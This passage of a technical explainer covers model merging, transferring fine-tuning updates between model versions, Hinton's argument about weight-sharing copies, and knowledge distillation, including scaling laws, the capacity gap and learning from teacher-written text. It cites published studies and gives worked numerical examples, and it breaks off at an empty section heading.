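$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_0 + \frac{\tau_1 + \tau_2 + \dots + \tau_n}{n}$$

Suppose one weight is 0.50 in the base model, 0.56 in a mathematics specialist and 0.48 in a programming specialist. The changes are +0.06 and −0.02, which average +0.02, so the merged weight is 0.52. Repeating this for every weight takes minutes and needs no training data. Subtracting a task vector instead of adding it can weaken an ability.

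Merging requires models with a shared origin because a weight's effect depends on its position in a particular network. Suppose two networks sort pictures of cats and dogs, and a positive output means "cat". In the first, hidden unit 1 responds to cats and adds 1 to the output, while unit 2 responds to dogs and subtracts 1. The second has the same two units in the opposite order. Both classify every picture correctly, but averaging their output weights gives $(1 - 1)/2 = 0$ for each unit, so the merged network outputs 0 for every picture. Large networks trained from different random starting points have thousands of units per layer in unrelated orders. Copies of one base model start with the same order, and fine-tuning usually changes the weights too little to disturb it.

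Models fine-tuned from the same base can still merge badly. In *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse* (2026), Cao, Ran and colleagues fine-tuned several base models on each of eight language-classification tasks, then merged the eight specialists from each base. They tried five merging methods and compared the merged model's accuracy on each task with the specialist's. Accuracy typically fell 10–25% with four of the methods, and often fell further with the fifth.

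The average hides large differences between tasks. With simple averaging of the 14-billion-weight Qwen2.5 specialists, accuracy at judging whether a film review was positive fell from 97.1% to 95.1%. On WNLI, a test of what pronouns refer to, it fell from 84.5% to 12.7%, far worse than guessing between the test's two possible answers. WNLI is very small and has a reputation for odd results, so the drop may be due more to the test than to merging. But Cao and colleagues also found large losses elsewhere. They merged 25 random groups of eight LoRA fine-tunes, all from the same 7-billion-weight model. In about two thirds of the groups, at least one task lost more than 30%, and only one group stayed within 10% of the originals.

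Some loss is unsurprising, since averaging eight task vectors divides each by eight. If only one specialist changed a particular weight, the merged model gets an eighth of that change. Cao and colleagues looked for a deeper cause and found that the choice of tasks predicted the damage much better than the choice of merging method. The damage was also easier to predict from how differently the specialists represented the same input in their hidden units than from how often their weight changes pointed in opposite directions, a popular predictor that was of little use.

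They also derive a theoretical floor for the damage. If the specialists' representations are up to $\Delta$ apart in a space of $d$ dimensions, they argue that no averaging method can bring the distortion below

$$\Delta^2 \cdot \frac{d}{2(d+1)}$$

which approaches $\Delta^2/2$ when $d$ is large. If distortion means the squared distance to the worst-served specialist, this can't hold for every pair of models, because the midpoint between two models is only $\Delta/2$ from each, which gives $\Delta^2/4$. The formula does fit the hardest case, in which $d + 1$ specialists are all equally far from one another.

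Other researchers put more weight on the merging method. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites evidence that success depends on the method as well as on the partner tasks. It also reports that many methods' advantages shrank or disappeared in tests that required a merged model to combine its parents' skills in ways no parent had learned. For example, a model merged from a Turkish specialist and a mathematics specialist might pass both parents' tests and still do badly on mathematics in Turkish.

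Merging can succeed when the aim is more modest. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) combined unrelated, already published fine-tuned models and measured general ability instead of each model's speciality. The merged model often beat both the base model and the best of its parents. The successful methods kept the weights close to the base, while methods that moved them far from it caused severe forgetting. The gains were small, though, and for Model Stock, one of the methods that stayed close to the base, they were well under a percentage point. Developers who need to keep each specialist's full ability can merge by distillation instead, which requires further training.

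### Moving an update to a newer model

When a company releases a new base model, everyone who fine-tuned the old one faces repeating the work. A shortcut is to add a task vector, the change that fine-tuning made to the old model's weights, to the new model's weights. Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, using the 8-billion-weight versions of Meta's Llama 3.0 and 3.1. Meta had published both base models and its own fine-tuned versions, called Instruct, so the researchers could subtract the base weights from the Instruct weights to get the task vector, then compare the resulting model with Meta's own Instruct model.

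| Model | GSM8K | MATH | GPQA | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 base | 56.6 | 19.3 | 21.9 | 36.4 |
| Llama 3.1 base + update from 3.0 | 79.8 | 29.9 | 32.6 | 83.3 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 86.5 | 50.3 | 31.3 | 80.5 |
| Llama 3.0 base + update from 3.1 | 82.8 | 44.7 | 25.9 | 76.6 |
| Llama 3.0 Instruct | 81.1 | 28.8 | 31.5 | 76.6 |

IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions, and GPQA consists of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The old update made the new base model follow instructions slightly better than Meta's official version. It also raised the GPQA score from 21.9 to 32.6, slightly above the official version's score, but guessing among four options would score 25, so none of these models did well.

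The MATH results show a limit of reusing an old update. Llama 3.1 with the old update scored 29.9, about the same as the old Instruct model and far below the new Instruct model's 50.3. When Lin and colleagues added the new update to the old base model, it scored 44.7. Most of the improvement in competition mathematics between the two releases therefore seems to have come from better fine-tuning, which the old update did not include.

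A small group that fine-tuned an older model for its own speciality can still benefit from applying that update to a newer version. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.0 Instruct on about 17,000 Turkish examples and added the resulting weight changes to Llama 3.1 Instruct. This raised Llama 3.1's score on a Turkish knowledge test from 27.7 to 43.2, matching the fine-tuned Llama 3.0. In Sinhala, Llama 3.1 already scored higher than the fine-tuned Llama 3.0, and the transfer lowered its score slightly, from 33.0 to 32.3.

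To find out how different the two models can be, the team used five saved copies from the training of OLMo 2, a fully public model with 7 billion weights. They fine-tuned each copy on the same mathematics problems and added the resulting weight update to the other copies. The last copy scored 65.5 on GSM8K without any fine-tuning. Adding the update from the copy just before it raised the score to 77.1, slightly above the 75.5 from fine-tuning it directly. Adding the update from the earliest copy lowered the score to 19.6. All five copies came from a single training run, so a common ancestor is not enough to make an update transfer well. Lin and colleagues conclude that the models must be close enough that every point on the straight line between their weights is also a working model, a property called linear mode connectivity.

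Several newer methods try to translate an update between more distant models:

- *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (2025) uses re-basin, which reorders one network's units to line up with the other's, as one could do with the cat and dog networks. It needs no retraining and no extra data.
- GradFix, from *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models* (2025), uses a few labelled examples to estimate whether each weight in the new model should go up or down, and keeps only the parts of the old update that agree. It beat plain addition on image and text classification, even with one example per category.
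- THESEUS, from *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training* (2026), works between models of different widths. It compares how the two models' hidden units respond to the same inputs, finds the rotation that best matches one set of responses to the other, and uses it to convert the update.

Classification is a fairly easy test, because the model only has to choose from a short list of labels. Moving the ability to write a long proof from one model to a dissimilar one would be a much stronger result.

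### Hinton's argument about identical copies

Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of distillation, thinks that exact copying gives digital systems an enormous advantage over people. He was already making this argument in the Cambridge lecture described in CSER's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023). Any suitable computer can run the same weights, whereas a brain's connections suit only its own neurons, so one person can't use another's. People have to learn from one another by imitating what others say and do, which Hinton calls slow and painful in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* But thousands of identical digital copies can each train on different data and average the changes to their weights, so every copy benefits from all the data.

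Laboratories already train large models this way. If $N$ copies share the same weights $\theta$, and copy $i$ computes the gradient $g_i$ on its own portion of the data, every copy makes the same change:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \cdot \frac{g_1 + g_2 + \dots + g_N}{N}$$

The number $\eta$ sets the step size. If the portions of data are equal, the result is the same as if one machine had processed them all together, and the copies remain identical.

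Hinton has given different estimates of digital copies' advantage over people in sharing information. The abstract of his June 2025 lecture in the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* series describes digital copies as "millions of times more efficient than us at sharing information". In a lecture in Hobart, according to the summary in Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026), he compared a billion bits shared by averaging weights with about 100 bits in a sentence, a ratio of ten million. In a lecture at Queen's University, also summarised by Stellar Moments, he put the advantage at billions of times. An interview excerpt, CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, may explain the larger figure. In it, he assumes that a trillion connections exchange about a trillion bits, equivalent to ten billion sentences. Estimates made this way grow with the size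 of the network, even if the copies have learned nothing more.

The main weakness of the figures is that most of the bits that copies exchange contain nothing new. *Deep Gradient Compression* (2017) found that 99.9% of the gradient information exchanged in ordinary distributed training was redundant. Hinton himself estimates that text contains about 6 bits of information a word, so a copy that has just read 1,000 words has taken in about 6,000 bits, even if it then sends out changes to a trillion weights.

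The copy could have passed on the same information in far fewer bits by sending the 1,000 words. Averaging saves the other copies the work of learning from them. With 10,000 copies, each can process one ten-thousandth of the data and still end up with weights shaped by all of it, whereas 10,000 people who wanted to know what a library contains would each have to read all of it. Hinton's conclusion still holds in this form, but the advantage comes mainly from learning in parallel, which a ratio of bits doesn't measure.

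Parallel study also has diminishing returns, so 10,000 copies don't necessarily learn 10,000 times as fast as one. If only one copy in 10,000 comes across a rare fact, averaging divides its influence on the weights by 10,000. A larger step can compensate, but only up to a point, because too large a step makes training unstable. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan and colleagues, 2018) found that each task has a batch size (the amount of data behind each averaged step) beyond which adding more data hardly speeds up learning.

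The copies must also stay close to one another, but they need not average after every step. In *DiLoCo* (2023), Douillard, Feng and colleagues trained eight copies separately for hundreds of steps between exchanges, and matched the results of constant synchronisation with about 500 times less communication. In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), Charles, Teston and colleagues found that the approach continued to work as models grew. But copies that train apart for much longer become separate specialists, and averaging them once at the end is the kind of merging that made Cao and colleagues' models lose so much accuracy.

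Hinton's argument therefore applies best to copies within one coordinated training run. A chatbot's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, so thousands of copies can answer questions without learning anything from one another. A developer can later train on the collected conversations, and the shared learning happens during that training run.

Networks of different shapes can't average their weights, so they usually have to learn from each other's outputs, as people do. They can still exchange far more information this way than people can in conversation. In the Queen's lecture, Hinton pointed out that at each step a teacher model can give a student a probability for each of the roughly 32,000 possible next tokens.

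## Learning from a teacher's output probabilities

To train a student on a teacher's probabilities, a developer runs both models on the same passage. At every position, each model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and an algorithm adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's. The teacher's weights stay fixed. The passage can be ordinary web text, so the teacher doesn't have to generate any text, and the method fits easily into pretraining.

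### One training step

Suppose the passage so far is "Add two cups of" and the next word in the text is "flour". A language model first computes a score, or logit, for every token, and then converts the scores into probabilities. Real models choose among tens of thousands of tokens, but three are enough for an example. Say the teacher's scores are 4 for "flour", 2 for "sugar" and 0 for "gravel". The conversion is

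$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

where $z_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $\tau$ is the temperature, normally 1. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even.

| Token | Teacher's score | Target from the text alone | Teacher's target, temperature 1 | Teacher's target, temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| flour | 4 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| sugar | 2 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
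| gravel | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.09 |

Ordinary pretraining treats "sugar" and "gravel" as equally wrong. If an untrained student gives each of the three tokens a probability of one third, training on the text alone raises the score for "flour" by 0.67 and lowers the other two scores by 0.33 each, before the algorithm multiplies these numbers by a step size. Training on the teacher's probabilities at temperature 1 raises the score for "flour" by 0.53 and lowers "sugar" by 0.22 and "gravel" by 0.32. The student therefore learns from a single recipe that sugar is more likely than gravel to be measured in cups.

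Raising the temperature matters most when the teacher is almost certain. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton and colleagues describe a handwritten 2 that the teacher gives a one-in-a-million chance of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion chance of being a 7. The difference shows that this 2 looks more like a 3 than a 7, but both probabilities are too small to have much effect on training. At a temperature of 20, which the team used in its digit experiments, the 3 gets about half the probability of the 2, and the 7 gets about a third.

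Developers can train on the teacher's probabilities and the actual next token together. If $p$ stands for the teacher's probabilities and $q$ for the student's, the loss at each position is

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\lambda)\,\bigl[-\log q_{\text{text}}\bigr] + \lambda\,\tau^2 \Bigl[-\sum_i p_i(\tau)\,\log q_i(\tau)\Bigr]$$

The first bracket is the ordinary pretraining loss, computed at temperature 1. Minimising the second is equivalent to minimising the forward KL divergence, which is smallest when the student matches the teacher exactly. The mixing weight $\lambda$ ranges from 0 (ordinary pretraining) to 1 (pure distillation). The factor $\tau^2$ compensates for the teacher loss's gradients, which shrink by roughly that factor at higher temperatures. Without it, changing the temperature would also change the relative influence of the two losses.

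High temperatures seem to be a poor choice for language models. In *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues found that a temperature of 1 worked best at every model size they tested, and that temperatures above 3 hurt performance, especially for small students. Unlike a handwritten digit, which has one right answer, a sentence can continue in many legitimate ways, and the teacher's unaltered probabilities describe how likely each of them is.

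### Why the extra probabilities help

Researchers don't agree on why distillation works. Hinton and colleagues credit the information in the probabilities of wrong answers, often called dark knowledge, as in their BMW example. Another explanation is that the teacher removes noise. One recipe with "flour" at a given position is only one sample of the words that could appear there, and a student would have to see dozens of similar recipes to learn from the text that "sugar" appears about 12% of the time. The teacher estimates such frequencies at every position. A third explanation is that distillation is a form of regularization, which means it discourages the student from fitting the quirks of its training data.

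An early speech-recognition experiment fits the noise explanation quite well. Hinton and colleagues trained ten networks with the same design and data but different random starting weights. A single network classified 58.9% of short slices of speech correctly, and averaging the predictions of all ten raised this to 61.1%. A network of the same design, distilled from that average, reached 60.8%. None of the ten was larger than the distilled network or had more training data, so the benefit probably came from averaging out their individual errors.

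Busbridge and colleagues' results make it harder to explain the benefits of distillation for language models by regularization alone. Their students saw most of their text only once and had little opportunity to memorise it, yet many still gained from distillation. The team also trained some students only on the teacher's most likely token. These students became overconfident, meaning that their top choice was right less often than the probability they gave it, and further training made this worse. Students that learned from all the probabilities were well calibrated, so the smaller values carry something useful. This finding is compatible with both the dark knowledge and noise reduction explanations, which overlap a good deal.

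### A law for the student's loss

A developer planning a distillation run has to choose a teacher, a student size and an amount of text. Busbridge and colleagues wanted a formula to predict the result of these choices. They used models with 143 million to 12.6 billion weights and up to 512 billion tokens of English web text, and set $\lambda$ to 1 so that the student learned only from the teacher. They based the formula on 697 distillation runs of three kinds.

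In one set of runs, the researchers used six fixed teachers, each trained on about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule of thumb. For each of four compute budgets, they trained students ranging from small ones with a lot of text to large ones with little. In another set, they kept four students fixed and varied the teachers, dividing each of four compute budgets between size and text in different ways. These runs could separate the effect of a teacher's size from the effect of its training. Finally, they paired ten teachers with students of five sizes and trained each student on several amounts of text, to cover as wide a range as possible.

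The resulting law is

$$L_S = L_T + \frac{R \, S}{L_T^{\,c_0}}$$

with

$$S = \left(A\,N_S^{-\alpha} + B\,D_S^{-\beta}\right)^{\gamma}$$

$$R = \left(1 + r^{1/f_1}\right)^{-c_1 f_1}, \qquad r = \frac{L_T}{d_1 \tilde{L}_S}$$

$L_S$ is the student's loss on real text and $L_T$ is the teacher's. Everything after $L_T$ is the extra loss from imperfect copying, and it has three parts:

- The factor $S$ depends on the student's number of weights, $N_S$, and its number of distillation tokens, $D_S$. It shrinks as either grows, because a larger or longer-trained student copies better.
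- Dividing by $L_T^{\,c_0}$ makes the extra loss grow as the teacher improves. Better teachers are harder to copy.
- The factor $R$ compares the teacher with $\tilde{L}_S$, the loss the student would have reached through ordinary pretraining on the same amount of text. If the teacher is much the weaker learner of the two, this factor is close to zero and the student copies it almost perfectly.

The team fitted the remaining constants to its results. Of these, $d_1$ sets the point where $R$ changes from one behaviour to the other, and $f_1$ and $c_1$ control how sharply and how strongly it changes. The law matched the measured losses to within about 1%, including for models stronger than those used in the fit.

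The law doesn't include the teacher's size or how much text it was trained on. A small teacher with long training and a large one with short training produce equally good students if their losses are the same, so a developer should normally pick the smaller one, which costs less to run. Yang and colleagues fitted a separate law to distilled image classifiers, and theirs includes the teacher's size. The two laws need not conflict, because a teacher's size helps determine its loss.

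### When distillation is worth its cost

Running a teacher is expensive. If $F_S$ and $F_T$ are the amounts of computation that the student and teacher need to process one token, and $D_T$ is the number of tokens in the teacher's own training, the total is roughly

$$\text{compute} \approx 3F_S D_S + F_T\,(a\,D_S + 3b\,D_T)$$

Training a model takes about three times as much computation per token as running it, which is why the formula has factors of three. The switch $a$ is 1 if the developer has to run the teacher for this student, and 0 if the teacher's probabilities are already available. The switch $b$ is 1 if the total includes the computation used to train the teacher.

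$F$ is roughly proportional to a model's number of weights. For a student with 1 billion weights and a teacher with 7 billion, training the student takes three times the student's $F$ per token and running the teacher takes about seven times, so computing the teacher's probabilities takes more than twice as much compute as training the student. Storing the probabilities for reuse also takes a lot of space. With the study's vocabulary of 32,168 tokens, a passage of 4,096 tokens produces about 132 million probabilities. Keeping only the largest ones saves space, but it made the students worse unless they also trained on the actual next tokens.

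Busbridge and colleagues used the law to find the best student for a given amount of compute. If the teacher already exists, distillation beats ordinary pretraining up to a level of compute that rises with the student's size. The same can hold if the developer has to train the teacher but will distil many students from it or sell access to it, since the compute used to train it is then shared across those uses. If the developer has to train a teacher for only one student, ordinary pretraining is better.

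How much compute distillation saves is less clear. Busbridge and colleagues estimate that it takes about three quarters of the usual compute for a student with 500 million weights and half for one with 10 billion. They say these figures apply when all the teacher's compute is counted, but elsewhere they find that distillation saves nothing in that case.

A developer whose compute budget must cover both the teacher and the student should usually avoid a very large teacher. As the budget grows, the optimal teacher size rises to slightly above the student's and then levels off, because a larger teacher needs more compute to process each token the student trains on. Additional compute is better used to train the teacher for longer.

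Enough text or compute removes distillation's advantage entirely. A student's number of weights limits which patterns it can represent, and distillation doesn't change that limit. With unlimited text, ordinary pretraining would find the best available setting of the weights. Distillation can reach a good setting sooner, but it cannot reach a better one, and a badly chosen teacher can keep the student from getting there at all. For a student with 200 million weights and unlimited text, the fitted constants give approximately these losses:

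| Teacher's loss | Distilled student's loss |
|---|---|
| 2.6 | 2.60 |
| 2.4 | 2.43 |
| 2.2 | 2.37 |
| 2.0 | 2.41 |
| 1.8 | 2.47 |

With unlimited text, ordinary pretraining would reach a loss of about 2.38, and only distillation from a teacher with a loss near 2.2 would match it. The researchers did not build this match into the formula, so it is a useful check on the law, although no experiment can test a prediction about unlimited text. The result also suggests starting with distillation and switching to ordinary pretraining once the early gains are over, which Busbridge and colleagues propose but did not try.

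By contrast, Beyer and colleagues (2022) found in earlier work on images that distillation worked best over very long training runs. Their networks were trained on a limited set of pictures many times, whereas the language models were rarely trained on the same text twice. Busbridge and colleagues are unsure whether this difference explains the disagreement.

### Why a better teacher can produce a worse student

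In the table above, lowering the teacher's loss from 2.2 to 1.8 makes the student worse. This effect, called the capacity gap, appeared in the experiments as well as in the formula. As teachers improved, the KL divergence between teacher and student kept growing, and eventually the student stopped benefiting from a better teacher. The mismatch was greatest on the tokens the teacher was most confident about.

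Busbridge and colleagues proved that a more accurate teacher can also produce a worse student in a simple mathematical model, where a function is a sum of components, each with a coefficient. Suppose the true function has four components, all with a coefficient of 1, and the student can represent only the first two. For both teacher and student, the square root of the sum of the squared coefficients can be at most 1.2. A teacher that also has only the first two components would set each coefficient to 0.85, while a teacher with all four would set each to 0.6 to stay within the limit. The four-component teacher is closer to the true function, at a distance of 0.80 instead of 1.43. But the student can copy only two of its coefficients, and because those are 0.6 instead of 0.85, the student's distance from the true function rises from 1.43 to 1.52.

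Real networks have no explicit limit of this kind, so the proof shows only one way a capacity gap can arise. The team also trained small networks on an artificial puzzle with both easy and hard cases. As the teacher became wider, a medium-sized student first improved and then got worse. Giving a wide teacher more training data had a similar effect, so the gap depends on how good the teacher is as well as on its size. A student can therefore be well matched to a large teacher that was trained only briefly, or poorly matched to a small one that is too good for it. Other researchers have tried to narrow the gap by stopping the teacher's training early, or by first distilling into a model of intermediate size.

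### Students that outperform their teachers

A student can also end up better than its teacher. In experiments by Busbridge and colleagues, this happened when the student was larger than the teacher and distillation text was limited. With more text, the student's loss rose again until it matched the teacher's. A larger student can represent everything the teacher does, including its mistakes, and with enough examples it copies those too. The researchers don't explain the temporary advantage, but perhaps the student learns the teacher's broad patterns before its individual errors.

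The law can't reproduce these cases because every part of the term it adds to $L_T$ is positive, so it always predicts a student at least slightly worse than its teacher. It can still be accurate to 1% on average, but this limitation is a reason not to rely on it when the teacher is weaker than the student.

Weak teachers matter in practice because the best teacher available for a new flagship model is often its smaller predecessor. In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, Lu and Liu (2026) trained 24 teachers with 0.7 to 8 billion weights on 10 to 300 billion tokens each, then distilled each into a student with 1.7 billion weights trained on 50 billion tokens. Unlike Busbridge and colleagues, they trained the students on a mix of the teacher's probabilities and the actual next tokens, and chose the best mix for each teacher.

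One teacher, which differed from the student only in its random seed and had the same size and amount of training, improved the student's average score on 15 question-answering and reasoning tests by 1.5% relative to ordinary pretraining. As in the speech experiment, superior knowledge can't explain this gain, but noise reduction might. Even a teacher with 0.7 billion weights, trained on 30 billion tokens, raised the test average by 1.3%, although it made the student slightly worse at predicting text like its training data. That teacher worked best with a mixing weight of only 0.2, so the text provided most of the training signal. The weakest teachers, trained on 10 billion tokens and with no more weights than the student, made the student worse on every measure.

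### Where the teacher's loss stops being a good guide

Lu and Liu's experiment also tests the claim that only the teacher's loss matters. They measured performance by perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the power of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 12 is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens. The claim held up well on text from the same source as the training data. When the teacher had a high weight in the mixture, its loss predicted the student's improvement, and the relationship was nearly the same for teachers of all four sizes.

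On text from other sources, each teacher size had its own line. At the same loss, smaller teachers tended to produce better students, perhaps because they had needed more training text to reach that loss and had therefore seen a wider range of material. The results for teachers with 300 billion tokens show how the ranking can change:

| Teacher's weights | Teacher's own perplexity | Student's gain, similar text | Student's gain, other text | Student's gain, test scores |
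|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 billion | 12.5 | 0.9% | 4.4% | 1.5% |
| 1.7 billion | 10.2 | 3.3% | 7.6% | 4.3% |
| 3.8 billion | 8.3 | 4.3% | 7.4% | 3.5% |
| 8.0 billion | 6.8 | 4.0% | 7.2% | 2.8% |

The largest teacher was by far the best model, but the teacher the same size as the student helped more on other text and on the tests. More training could also make a large teacher less useful. The 8-billion-weight teacher raised the student's test scores by 4.3% when trained on 30 billion tokens, but by only 2.8% when trained on 300 billion.

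The reversals in the test scores are small, though. The ordinary student averaged about 40% on the tests, so the difference between relative gains of 4.3% and 2.8% is about 0.6 percentage points. Lu and Liu also chose the mixing weight using the same kind of results that they report, which tends to favour lucky runs. It is safer to conclude that, beyond a certain point, making the teacher stronger adds little. *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports a similar limit in a form of distillation where the student trains on its own attempts.

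Busbridge and colleagues could learn little about how well difficult abilities transfer, because most of their models scored near chance on GSM8K's word problems and on MMLU, a broad test of school and professional knowledge. The models' results on easier English tests did follow the loss closely. The law is therefore useful for predicting how well a student will model text, but its predictions about reasoning are much less certain.

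### Distillation in current pretraining

Companies that have used teacher probabilities to pretrain models include Google (the Gemma and Gemini families), NVIDIA (Minitron) and Apple (its foundation models). *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) describes the method as increasingly common for the strongest small language models. But according to Lu and Liu, recent commercial models rely mainly on teacher-written text.

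Pretraining with a teacher may also strengthen some of the student's abilities and weaken others. In *Distilled Pretraining*, Goyal, Lopez-Paz and Ahuja (2025) found that distilled models gained much more from test-time scaling (spending extra computation on a question, for example by making many attempts) than models pretrained without a teacher. But the distilled models were worse at in-context learning, where a model adapts to examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. The damage was greatest for simple copying, where the model finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and repeats what came after it. This may be because the correct next token is already certain in such cases, so the teacher's probabilities add no useful information and any error in them misleads the student.

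Another obstacle is that the teacher and student normally need the same list of tokens, because otherwise their probabilities refer to different things. *Breaking the Token Ceiling* (2026) deals with students that read and write single bytes, the units in which computers store text. One of its methods adds up the probabilities of the teacher's tokens that begin with the same bytes. If the teacher gives "the" a probability of 0.5, "this" 0.2 and "cat" 0.3, the student's target for the next byte is 0.7 for "t" and 0.3 for "c". A second method adds a marker for the end of each token, which preserves the teacher's original distribution.

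## Learning from text a teacher has written

A student can learn from text that its teacher writes, without access to the teacher's probabilities. This works even when the two models have different token lists, because the student can split any text into its own tokens. It also works when the teacher's owner hides the probabilities, and an outsider can do it without the owner's permission. Kim and Rush named the method sequence-level distillation in 2016, when they used it for machine translation.

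A developer collects prompts, has the teacher answer each one, throws out answers that look bad, and fine-tunes the student on the rest.

### Why written answers are enough

In the earlier recipe example, the teacher's probabilities after "Add two cups of" were about 0.87 for "flour", 0.12 for "sugar" and 0.02 for "gravel". If the teacher finishes the sentence 1,000 times, it will write "flour" about 867 times, "sugar" 117 times and "gravel" 16 times. Each "flour" pushes an untrained student's score for "flour" up by 0.67, and each "sugar" or "gravel" pushes it down by 0.33. The average push is +0.53, the same as when the student trains on the probabilities themselves.

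The same holds for whole answers. If $p$ is the teacher and $q$ the student, fine-tuning on $n$ sampled answers $y_1, \dots, y_n$ to a prompt $x$ minimises

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log q(y_i \mid x) \;\approx\; -\sum_y p(y \mid x)\,\log q(y \mid x)$$

Thinking Machines Lab points out that the left side is an unbiased estimate of the right side, which a developer with full access would minimise.

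The estimate is noisy, though. With 16 answers instead of 1,000, there is a 14% chance that "sugar" never appears and a 77% chance that "gravel" never does. The noise is worse in a long solution, because any two answers soon diverge and most positions occur in only one answer. At those positions, the training data contains the token the teacher picked but doesn't show whether it was an obvious choice or a near tie.

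One advantage of sampling over copying probabilities is that a developer can select the best answers. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that DeepSeek's R1 solved 79.8% of the 2024 AIME problems on a single attempt, and that at least one of 64 attempts was right for 90.0% of them. A student trained only on the correct attempts would learn from better answers than R1 usually gives.

In practice this kind of selection may matter less than one would expect. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, ran more than 1,000 experiments on how to build such a dataset. For each option they fine-tuned the same 7-billion-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 31,600 examples, then averaged its scores on eight tests of mathematics, programming and science. The average was 40.0 when they kept only answers to mathematics questions that passed a check by another model, and 41.6 when they kept the same number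 at random. None of their filters did clearly better than keeping everything. The researchers didn't establish why, but possible reasons are that a wrong solution still contains many sound steps and that a filter tends to remove the hardest questions.

Choosing the questions mattered much more. Drawing programming questions from the two best sources gave an average score of 41.3, compared with 36.4 for the best 16, so adding sources just for variety didn't improve results. Picking questions that a model rated as difficult or answered at length also helped. Asking the teacher for 16 answers to each question worked about as well as finding new questions, which is useful because good questions are scarce.

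### Imitating ChatGPT in 2023

The first popular uses of the method were chatbots that several groups made in early 2023 by fine-tuning small public models on ChatGPT's answers. Some groups claimed to have nearly matched ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They trained their own imitators by fine-tuning models with 1.5 billion to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens of conversations that users had posted online.

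Human raters judged about 70% of answers from the best model trained to imitate ChatGPT to be as good as ChatGPT's or better, but they were mostly responding to style. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, Meta's LLaMA model did so 13% of the time before this training and 81% of the time afterwards. A second answer from ChatGPT to the same question used a list 83% of the time. The share of LLaMA's answers written in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%.

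Accuracy was another matter. These are the scores on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge on which ChatGPT scored 31:

| Fine-tuning data | LLaMA, 7 billion weights | LLaMA, 13 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| About 6,000 ChatGPT-written factual questions and answers | 22 | 27 |

Training on the broad conversations lowered the models' scores. Some of this drop may come from the scoring, which requires an exact match, so a chatty answer can fail even if it contains the right name. But broad imitation also didn't improve results on tests of programming or general knowledge, while using a larger base model did. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model gets most of its abilities from pretraining, and that a modest amount of fine-tuning mainly changes how it presents what it learned there.

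The last row of the table shows that narrow imitation closed about a third of the gap to ChatGPT for the smaller model and nearly two thirds for the larger one. So even in 2023, the method could work when the training text resembled the test.

### Reasoning traces

A reasoning trace is the long working that a model like R1 writes before its final answer, including checks, dead ends and changes of approach. DeepSeek fine-tuned five other public models on the same 800,000 samples from R1 as the 32-billion-weight student described earlier. The four students from the Qwen line scored as follows, with two other models for comparison:

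| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA (science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| Student, 1.5 billion weights | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Student, 7 billion | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Student, 14 billion | 69.7 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Student, 32 billion | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| RL without a teacher, 32 billion | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |

A program or an answer key determines the scores, so these are not gains in style. The student with 32 billion weights also beat the copy trained only with RL by 17 points in programming, but only by 94.3 to 91.6 on the easier MATH problems. The smallest student had more mixed results, scoring three times as high as GPT-4o in competition mathematics but far below it in science and programming.

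Guha and colleagues showed that outsiders could do even better with public data. Their final dataset, OpenThoughts3, has 850,000 examples in mathematics, 250,000 in programming and 100,000 in science. Training on it raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on the 2025 AIME from 8.0 to 53.3, compared with 38.0 for DeepSeek's student of the same size. The team had kept that test out of its experiments until the end.

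So why did imitation look so poor in 2023 and so good in 2025? Several things had changed at once:

- The text contained the working. A ChatGPT answer from 2023 usually gave a conclusion and a short explanation, whereas a trace shows the student each step it has to learn.
- The students were better prepared. Qwen2.5 models had seen far more mathematics and code in pretraining than LLaMA had.
- There was more text. If R1's samples averaged only 2,000 tokens, 800,000 of them would come to 1.6 billion tokens, more than ten times the largest 2023 dataset.
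- The goal was narrower. The 2023 imitators were supposed to match ChatGPT at everything, and most of the reasoning data covered three subjects that the tests also covered.

No experiment separates these causes cleanly. Quantity can't be the whole explanation, since training on just the 920 AIME solutions by R1 described earlier greatly improved a 32-billion-weight Qwen model. That result suggests that the working and the student's pretraining matter more than quantity, which would also support much of what Gudibande and colleagues said about base models.

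Their warning about knowledge also seems to have held up. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard questions written by specialists, many of which depend on obscure facts. On its multiple-choice questions, the model trained on OpenThoughts3, a set of over a million examples of careful reasoning, scored 10.2, while the same model without that training scored 12.7.

### What another ten points costs

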